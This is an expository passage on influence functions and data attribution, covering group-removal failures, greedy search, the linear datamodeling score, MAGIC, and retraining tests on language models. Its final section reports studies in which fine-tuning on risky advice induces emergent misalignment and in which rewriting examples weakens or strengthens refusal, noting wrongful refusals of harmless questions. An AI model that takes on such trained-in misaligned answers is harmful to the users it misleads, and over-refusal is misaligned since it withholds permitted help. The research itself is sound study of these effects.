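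Removing a small group can also reverse an estimate that has a small standard error. In Oregon, a lottery decided which low-income adults could sign up for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Having Medicaid raised the share of people who rated their health as better than "poor" by an estimated 9.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8. Removing 155 of the roughly 23,000 people in the analysis changed the estimate to −0.3 points, and removing 219 changed it to −3.0 points, which was statistically significant.

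Broderick and colleagues explain this by splitting the largest predicted change into two factors. One is the noise $\hat\sigma$, which measures how widely the influence scores are spread. The other depends mainly on the share of data removed, and for 1% of the data it is about 0.027 if the scores follow a bell curve. The standard error is $\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, so dropping the worst 1% can move the estimate by about

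$$0.027\,\sqrt{n}$$

standard errors. That is half a standard error for 400 observations, 3.4 for 16,500 and 27 for a million. A larger sample shrinks the standard error but does not make the result less sensitive to dropping 1% of the data. Broderick and colleagues do not recommend discarding results that fail the test. They suggest being more careful about applying them to somewhat different populations.

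Rerunning the analysis without the selected points can prove that removing a small group overturns the finding, however crude the method that selected the points. But if the rerun changes little, a different group of the same size might still overturn the finding.

### Amplification and cancellation

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, study why sorting points by influence can pick the wrong group in least-squares regression. Part of the reason is that influence ignores leverage, an error that is easy to correct for single points. They also prove that sorting can fail even when the exact effect of removing each point is known, because the effect of removing several points together may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

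They call one cause amplification, meaning that removing a group has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' individual effects. In their small example, a line is fitted to a few points. One pair of neighbouring points has large residuals and the largest individual effects, and another pair has high leverage. Removing one high-leverage point changes the line little because its neighbour keeps the line close to where it was, but removing both lets the line move much further. The high-leverage pair is therefore the most influential group of two, but sorting points by their individual effects selects the other pair.

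For $c$ identical points with leverage $h$ each, Hu and colleagues give the ratio between the effect of removing all of them and the effect of removing one:

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

Suppose two identical points each have a leverage of 0.1, and removing either one alone changes the prediction by 1.5. In another pair of identical points, each has a leverage of 0.4, and removing either one alone changes the prediction by 1. By the formula, removing the first pair changes the prediction by 3.4 and removing the second changes it by 6.

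The opposite problem is cancellation, in which removing an extra point reduces the effect. In Hu and colleagues' example, removing either of the two points with the largest individual effects raises the prediction, but removing both raises it less than removing only the stronger one. The numbers below are invented but follow the method in their proof. The five points have inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and labels −1, 0, 0, 0 and −2. The target is the fitted line's prediction at an input of 2/3, which is −0.73 before any points are removed.

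| Point removed | Change when removed alone | Further change once the point at 2 is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Input −2 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Input −1 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Input 0 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Input 1 | −0.30 | +0.40 |
| Input 2 | +0.83 | – |

For a group of two, sorting by individual effect picks the points at 2 and −2, the only ones with positive effects. Removing both raises the prediction by 0.73, less than the 0.83 from removing the point at 2 alone. Removing the best pair, the points at 2 and 1, raises it by 1.23. Sorting leaves out the point at 1 because removing it alone lowers the prediction.

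Sorting points by score does not work for some targets. For example, if the target is the training loss without a penalty, its gradient is zero at the trained parameters, so every point has a score of zero.

### When the approximations miss the group

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for failures in data that could plausibly arise in practice. They built regressions in which dropping at most 1% of the points reverses the sign of a slope, and checked whether several search methods found such a group. In the five cases below, the slope on the full data is positive. The table shows the results of sorting by influence and of a greedy search that removes one point at a time and refits the model after each removal.

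| Data | Points removed | Slope predicted by influence | Actual slope after sorting | Actual slope after greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distant outlier | 1 of 1,001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | −1.000 |
| Small distant cluster | 10 of 1,010 | 0.46 | 0.28 | −0.99 |
| Small cluster beside a narrow main group | 10 of 1,010 | 6.72 | 5.38 | −1.05 |
| Activity of two genes in mouse brain cells | 656 of 65,539 (greedy: 172) | 0.451 | 0.355 | −0.003 |
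| House price and pool area | 3 of 340 | 67.9 | 39.8 | −6.7 |

In the first case, 1,000 points follow a falling line and one point lies a million units away along both axes. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the outlier, which makes its residual, and hence its influence score, nearly zero. Sorting by influence score therefore picks an ordinary point. Scoring each point by its exact individual effect solves this case because the group being sought has only one member.

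Exact individual effects do not help in the other four cases. In the second case, the main group and the distant cluster each have a falling trend, but a line fitted to all the data slopes upward because of the cluster. Sorting picked eight of the ten distant points and two ordinary ones. The two remaining distant points were enough to keep the slope positive. In the third case, the main points have almost the same input, so they provide little information about the slope, and the ten points beside them largely determine it.

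Statisticians call this masking, because one outlier hides the effect of another. Huang and colleagues prove that masking can be complete. As two points with the same input move further out along a line with slope 1, the sum of their exact individual effects on the fitted slope tends to zero, but removing both still changes it by about 2 if the remaining data have a slope of −1.

Influence scores can identify the right points to remove but mispredict the effect of removing them. This happened in a regression with three body measurements of saltmarsh sparrows as input features. The scores predicted that removing one bird would change a negative coefficient to −0.40, but when Huang and colleagues removed the bird and refitted the model, the coefficient was +0.40. Anyone who chooses points by sorting their influence scores should therefore refit the model without them, whatever change the scores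 predict.

All the groups that the sort missed had very high leverage and stood out in simple plots. Huang and colleagues recommend drawing such plots alongside the search. This is easy with one input feature, but with thousands, a group may not stand out in any single plot.

### What greedy search repairs

Greedy search removes the point with the largest individual effect, refits the model, scores the remaining points again and repeats. In the five-point example, it first removes the point at 2. Based on the new scores, shown in the last column, it then removes the point at 1, which gives the best pair. Hu and colleagues prove that greedy search finds the best pair under cancellation, provided that this pair includes the single most influential point.

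In Huang and colleagues' tests, greedy search with exact individual effects found a suitable group every time. Greedy search with influence scores missed the lone outlier, because it refits the model only after removing a point, so refitting can't correct the first choice. The exact version took 75 seconds on a laptop to search for the most influential 1% of 75,000 points with 50 features, while sorting by influence took 0.03 seconds. Two methods designed for regression, which solve an optimisation problem over the weights of all the points, took about an hour or more.

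Hu and colleagues also compared sorting with greedy search on a regression for concrete strength, a logistic regression and a small neural network that classifies digits. Greedy search found groups with larger effects on average for every group size they tried. For the network, they averaged the results of five training runs to reduce noise. Refitting five networks after every removal took so much computation that they approximated the scores and the search. For a large network, removing even a hundred points one at a time would require a hundred new training runs.

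Greedy search does not fix amplification in general, because it never reverses a removal. In the delivery example with 0.4-minute delays at depot B, removing one late delivery lowers the sum of the parameters by 0.101 at depot A and by 0.100 at depot B, so greedy search removes the one at A. The next three removals at A lower the sum by 0.103, 0.105 and 0.107, while a first removal at B would still lower it by only 0.100. After four steps the search has lowered the sum by 0.417, exactly as sorting did. It has missed the group that would lower the sum by 1.6, because finding that group requires a slightly worse first step.

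Greedy algorithms are guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value for problems with diminishing returns, where each extra item adds less as the selection grows. Amplification is the reverse of diminishing returns, so the guarantee does not apply. Hu and colleagues suggest searching with the second-order estimate of Basu and colleagues, which includes interactions between points, but this replaces the sort with a harder optimisation problem. They expect that better answers will always take more computation. A close variant of the search in linear regression is known to be NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

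It is less clear how often greedy search fails in practice. Huang and colleagues constructed datasets on which it fails, but they found no realistic data on which the version with exact effects failed. Their tests covered regressions with few features, and in each one some method had already found a damaging group. If every method had missed such a group, the dataset would have looked robust and would not have been counted as a failure.

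Hu and colleagues also question the linear datamodeling score, because it adds up a method's scores and so cannot show whether the method handles interactions correctly. The test might therefore favour methods that fit the additivity assumption over those that give better answers about groups.

### Choosing data to add

A developer may also want to search a large pool of examples for the few that would most improve a model. Adding up individual scores is misleading here too, because near-duplicates of a helpful example all get high scores, even though the second copy usually improves the model less than the first.

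In the four-number example, the mean starts at 4, and each added copy of the 10 is predicted to raise it by 1.5. The predicted mean after adding ten copies is therefore 19, although no number in the data is above 10. The actual mean would be 8.3. If the goal is a low loss on a test value of 6, the loss starts at 2 and additive influence predicts that every copy lowers it by 3, so the analyst would keep adding copies.

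The pairwise term of Heo and colleagues accounts for the target's curvature. With this term, the formula predicts that the first copy lowers the loss by 1.875 and the second raises it by 0.375, so the selection stops after one. That is too early in this tiny example, since two copies would bring the mean to exactly 6. The formula still overestimates how far each copy moves the mean, so it overestimates the overlap between copies.

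Heo and colleagues use the term in a greedy selection. Each step adds the candidate with the best score, which combines the candidate's own influence with a penalty for similarity to the examples already chosen. Unlike greedy removal with refitting, this needs no training between steps, because the method computes each candidate's estimated parameter change once and then only updates a running total. However, every score is still based on the original model.

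They first tested the method on two sets of small images, one of digits and one of clothing. They selected images from pools of 5,000 and trained a small network on only those images. Selecting by additive influence did worse than selecting at random. Small selections made this way came mostly from a few classes, so the network saw few images from the others. Adding the pairwise term made the mix of classes about as even as in a random selection, and the test loss was lower than with any other method tested.

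The larger test used the language model Llama-3.1-8B and a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. Heo and colleagues trained the model briefly on a random sample to compute the scores. For each of seven tasks, they then selected 13,534 examples, 5% of the pool, and fine-tuned the original model on them. The results below are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Random choice | Additive influence | With the pairwise term |
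|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.75 | 19.35 | 52.69 |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 24.65 | 20.63 | 30.94 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 90.03 | 88.72 | 90.44 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 56.46 | 48.66 | 63.43 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.50 | 77.38 | 79.39 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.85 | 69.52 | 71.17 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 75.76 | 76.92 | 79.87 |
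| Average | 63.00 | 57.31 | 66.85 |

Additive influence did worse than random choice on six of the seven tasks. About two thirds of its average deficit comes from school mathematics alone, so its deficit on a typical task is smaller than the average. The pairwise term beat random choice on all seven, though by only 0.4 points on the science questions.

Two methods that pick examples resembling the task each scored about 58 on school mathematics, better than the pairwise term. Heo and colleagues suspect this is because the problems are so uniform that near-copies are the best training data. Averaged over all seven tasks, both methods scored below random choice.

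## Group removal tests in neural networks and language models

Heo and colleagues judged influence scores by whether they identified useful fine-tuning data. Researchers also check the scores directly by retraining neural networks and language models without some of their training data. The most common check is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), also used in the comparisons of Hessian approximations.

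### The linear datamodeling score

To compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), researchers sum the attribution scores of the examples in each of many random training subsets and retrain a model on each subset. For each query, the example whose output needs explaining, the LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' outputs, such as the negative loss. Researchers report the average over all queries. Li, Le and colleagues tested LoRIF this way on GPT-2 small, with 100 subsets that each held half of the training passages. They trained five models on each subset and averaged the outputs to reduce noise, so the test took 500 training runs.

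The LDS tests groups because every subset leaves a group out. Suppose each point's score is the predicted increase in loss from removing it. The scores of all the training points add up to a fixed total, so a subset with a high sum leaves out a group with a low sum. The LDS therefore measures whether the loss rises more when the omitted half has a higher predicted effect. All the groups are the same size, so differences in size cannot raise the correlation, as they may have done in the 2019 experiments.

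Random groups are the easy case, however, because the influence function underestimates all their effects by a similar factor and so still ranks them well. For example, in a small LDS test using the six ways to remove two of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influence function scores a perfect 1 even though every estimate is half the true size.

A random half also almost never omits a whole cluster. If only fifty emails contain the word "escrow", the chance that a random half leaves out all fifty is about one in a quadrillion. The influence estimate was too small by a factor of almost four when all fifty were removed, and no realistic LDS test would include that case. Random halves also almost never omit all of one hospital's patients or one annotator's examples. A high LDS is therefore good evidence that influence estimates are accurate for scattered groups, but weak evidence that they are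 accurate for groups with a common source.

A low LDS is also ambiguous because it can reflect training noise as well as errors in the method. Noise remains even after averaging five models, so a perfect method would score below 1, and the score alone does not show how far below.

### Differentiating the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the randomness from training by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the training examples, so that the same data always produce the same model. They then estimate how a particular model would have behaved if trained on different data, which they call single-model attribution. Most attribution methods instead estimate the average result of new training runs.

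If everything but the data is fixed, training is a calculation that takes the weights of the training points and produces the final model, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the model with respect to those weights. Suppose we fit a single number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 by gradient descent on the summed loss, starting at 0 with a learning rate of 1/8. Each step halves the distance to the mean, 4, and we stop after two steps, at $\theta = 3$. The 10 raises $\theta$ by $(10-0)/8 = 1.25$ per unit of weight in the first step. The second step halves that contribution to 0.625 and adds $(10-2)/8 = 1$. The derivative is therefore 1.625, and the predicted effect of removing the 10 is −1.625.

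| Point removed | Derivative of the training run | Influence formula at $\theta = 3$ | Retraining for two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 3 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| 10 | −1.63 | −1.75 | −1.78 |

The influence formula assumes that training has finished, so it gives the wrong sign for the 2 and no effect for the 3. The derivative of the training run accounts for the low starting point and the early stop. With more training steps, the two estimates would converge.

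MAGIC uses an earlier algorithm called REPLAY to work backwards through training and compute this derivative for all the training points at once. It then adds up the derivatives of the points in a group, just as ordinary influence functions add up their scores. This method still extrapolates linearly from a small change in weight to complete removal.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method, MAGIC, by removing random subsets of 1% of the training data. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the Spearman correlation between MAGIC's predicted losses and the actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also about the right size, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and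 EK-FAC to plot them on the same axes.

Removing random groups of 1% of the training data with a fixed seed is about as favourable to influence functions as a group test can be. The 0.96 is therefore not comparable with the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.39 for EK-FAC on random halves of the data, where training noise also lowers the score.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one derivative covers every group for a given query. But each new query needs another backward pass through the whole training run, so the queries in the LoRIF test would need 487 passes. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their study because it scales poorly to many queries. Predicting the average behaviour of new training runs also requires repeating the calculation for several seeds.

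MAGIC also requires the training routine to be what Ilyas and Engstrom call smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a point's weight should roughly double its effect on the output. Many standard routines are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom expect no additive method to work well on them. They suggest switching to a smoother version of the routine, which can often be close to the original. MAGIC needs the data order and optimiser settings used in training, so someone who has only the finished model cannot use it.

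### When the derivative stops predicting

Two studies from 2026 show how much the training recipe matters. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined methods that follow the training steps but assume plain gradient descent, although most modern models use AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the actual effect of dropping one example from one training step. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations.

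| Model | Learning rate | Plain-gradient formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

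Matching the optimiser improved every result, but the learning rate mattered about as much. A higher learning rate makes the linear approximation less accurate at each step, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. These tests dropped a single example from a single step, so they do not measure how the error grows with the size of a group.

MAGIC differentiates the optimiser's actual updates, so it has no optimiser mismatch, but it can still fail on long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. When they applied MAGIC to the full run of an 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies a number by about $10^{53}$, while the common 32-bit format cannot hold numbers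 above about $10^{38}$. Almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, with 12 retrained subsets each, and neither value was clearly different from zero.

MAGIC worked much better over short stretches. Lee and colleagues trained a saved copy of the model for a limited number of further steps and attributed only those steps. In a 152-million-parameter model, four stretches of 100 steps gave scores of 0.86 or more, and three of them reached 0.99. In the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 when they extended a stretch to 400 steps, and to 0.08 when they cut the batch from 512 text blocks to 64. They changed the batch size and the number of steps together, so they could not separate the two causes. They also tried to stabilise the full run with stronger damping in the optimiser, but the resulting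 model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 189 for the original.

Rankings of single text blocks did not carry over between runs either. When the seed, batch size or optimiser changed, the rank correlation between the old and new scores for the same blocks was between −0.01 and 0.09. A list of influential examples from MAGIC may therefore be accurate for one run but useless for the next, even on the same data.

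Results were more consistent for whole types of data. The arithmetic data came in four formats, including worked examples and bare facts such as "88 * 2 = 176". Worked examples and facts were more than twice as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and this pattern replicated across runs. Each format's average score was close to zero because its helpful and harmful blocks nearly cancelled out.

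Lee and colleagues then deleted each format in turn during a longer stretch of training and compared the result with removing the same number of random blocks. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random removal. It solved 126 without the facts. Worked examples share the format of the test problems, which probably explains part of their importance. The deletion covered more passes over the data than the attribution did, so it is not a strict test of the scores. But it shows why an average score near zero is a poor reason to consider a large, uniform group dispensable, since the model may be unable to learn the same thing from other blocks once the whole group is gone.

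### LoRIF's retraining tests

Li, Le and colleagues tested LoRIF and its predecessor LoGRA on single examples and on ranked groups, using GPT-2 small and Wikipedia text. For single examples, they limited the training data to 1,024 sequences and picked 50 at random to remove. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 more, each missing one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed had the same initial parameters and saw the remaining sequences in the same batches. Averaging over seeds reduced the noise that makes single retraining runs unreliable.

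The Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured effects of the 50 sequences, averaged over the 487 queries, was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. These correlations are much lower than the best figures in Koh and Liang's checks, but the test is also harder, because Koh and Liang retrained without the points that had the largest predicted effects, while the sequences here were chosen independently of the scores. Some noise must remain after 50 seeds, so the true agreement is probably somewhat higher.

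The group test used all 232,585 training passages. For each of ten queries, Li, Le and colleagues removed the passages with the highest or the lowest scores and retrained from the original starting point with three seeds. They then measured perplexity on the query, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. The table gives the average change for passages chosen by LoRIF.

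| Passages removed | Highest scores removed | Lowest scores removed |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The effects had the predicted sign at every size. The right-hand column is more convincing because removing data also shortens training, which on its own would normally raise the perplexity, yet removing the lowest-scoring quarter of the passages lowered it. The large rises in the other column are harder to interpret because the experiment did not include removing random passages for comparison. LoGRA gave similar results throughout. The two methods differed by at most 0.4, and for 128 passages the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

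These groups are far from random, so the experiment covers a case that the LDS leaves out, though it measures only the direction of each change. An analyst could use such scores to decide which passages to remove, but the results do not show whether the scores predict how much the perplexity will change.

### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with a certain property from a training corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the remaining sentences. They compared the two models on pairs of sentences that differ only in that property. If only the model trained on the full corpus preferred the correct sentence, they concluded that it had learned the property from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly for that model.

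The properties included four grammatical patterns. For reflexives, the model had to prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". The others were words such as "anymore" that need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"), quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"), and the word order of questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"). The corpora had between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each query, the researchers ranked a sample of five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the wrong one.

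The table gives results for the largest corpus. The first two columns of numbers show the percentage of pairs on which each model preferred the correct sentence (guessing would give 50). The last three show the percentage of the top ten training sentences that contained the pattern, counting only queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

| Pattern | Full model | Filtered model | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
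|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75 | 50 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Words that need a negation | 86 | 54 | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98 | 91 | 77 | 78 | 86 |
| Question word order | 59 | 45 | 37 | 15 | 50 |

K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian most closely, did best on all four patterns. Gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, did worst on three. This agrees with the earlier finding that less accurate Hessians usually give worse attributions. The ranking of the methods stayed the same however Sindlinger and colleagues decided which sentence a model preferred, but the figures changed. When they adjusted for sentence length, K-FAC's figure for reflexives rose from 30% to 46%, and its figure for words that need a negation fell from 51% to 28%, though only eight queries remained for that pattern.

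The test for facts used pairs of entities such as Warsaw and Poland. Filtering removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was not too common. This had much less effect on facts than on grammar. On facts with enough support in the corpus, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1%, and for a second model trained on Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%. Only 52 facts in the first case and 261 in the second met the condition that the full model got them right and the filtered model did not. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities in the first case, and at most 26% in the second. TrackStar did best, followed closely by K-FAC.

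The sentences without the target property were often relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a high-ranking sentence might resemble "the boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to the subject. On Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some top sentences, including some of these, had no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

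BM25, the search engine formula, beat every influence method on reflexives, but the test design helped it. The two sentences in each pair differ only in whether they use "himself" or "herself", so the difference between their BM25 scores depends only on those words, and any sentence that contains "himself" has a reflexive. The same design hurt BM25 on facts, because pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 returned sentences about France whether or not they mentioned Paris. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, BM25 improved substantially on facts.

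In practice, an analyst rarely has a matching wrong sentence. With influence functions, ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well as comparing it with the wrong one for facts, quantifiers and question word order. For reflexives and words that need a negation, the comparison was essential.

A bigger corpus did not make the removed sentences easier to find. For reflexives, the methods found more of them in the smaller models, and for the other patterns corpus size made only a modest difference. The results from the smallest models need some caution. The model trained on 68 million tokens preferred the correct reflexive only 58% of the time, or 62% after filtering, which is so close to guessing that some of the queries that met the condition probably did so by luck. The results also come from a single seed per corpus size.

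The filtered models show the effect of removing the whole group, but influence functions score one sentence at a time. If thousands of sentences contain reflexives, removing any one of them may hardly change the model, and removing a sentence without a reflexive, such as one about a hurt knee, may change it just as much. Low precision could come from poor influence estimates, or from accurate estimates of individual effects that do not add up to the group's effect. Distinguishing the two would require retraining without the high-ranking sentences that lack the pattern.

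### Deleting and reweighting fine-tuning data

If high-influence examples cause a behaviour, deleting them should weaken it. Rosser and Lee tested this on OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples, a small sample of its developers' fine-tuning data, and studied seven behaviours of the resulting assistant, such as using bold text, refusing harmful requests and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC and with several methods that do not use gradients, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

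Except for refusal, removing the top examples was mostly no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet the model validated feelings just as often after the top 10% were removed. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of these behaviours were already present in the model before fine-tuning, and that almost any chat data brings them out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of them. If they are right, no small group of examples is responsible, and filtering would fail even with accurate scores.

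They also built a test with a known responsible group by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on such bad advice can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Each method then removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

| Removed by | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
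| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found more of the risky examples than random choice did, but the 1,751 it missed were enough to preserve most of the misalignment. With about 800 answers per model, the gap between EK-FAC and random choice is within sampling error. The judge, which read each example, did far better. Deleting most of a harmful group can therefore have little effect, because the remaining examples train the model in the same behavior.

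Luo and colleagues found that rewriting high-influence examples changed how often models declined unanswerable questions, while deleting them did not. To test whether the strength of the intervention explained this difference, they varied the weights of the selected examples, but larger changes in weight did not consistently produce larger changes in behaviour. They then repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the older OLMo 2 family. The table gives the model's score on one benchmark of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The unmodified fine-tuning run scored 0.792.

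| Change to the selected examples | Predicted helpful | Predicted harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

"Helpful" and "harmful" here refer to the predicted effect on refusal. If the influence scores were reliable for reweighting, deleting the helpful examples would have lowered the benchmark score and deleting the harmful ones would have raised it, but both gave 0.784. Rewriting answers as refusals worked best on the selected examples. Rewriting them as compliance weakened refusal about as much on random examples as on the helpful ones, so the influence scores added little for that purpose on this benchmark. Luo and colleagues found a larger advantage from using the influence scores on another benchmark, where the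 score was 0.416 after rewriting the helpful examples and 0.631 after rewriting random ones.

Turning the helpful examples into refusals improved safety but lowered the score on XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless questions, from 0.516 to 0.252.
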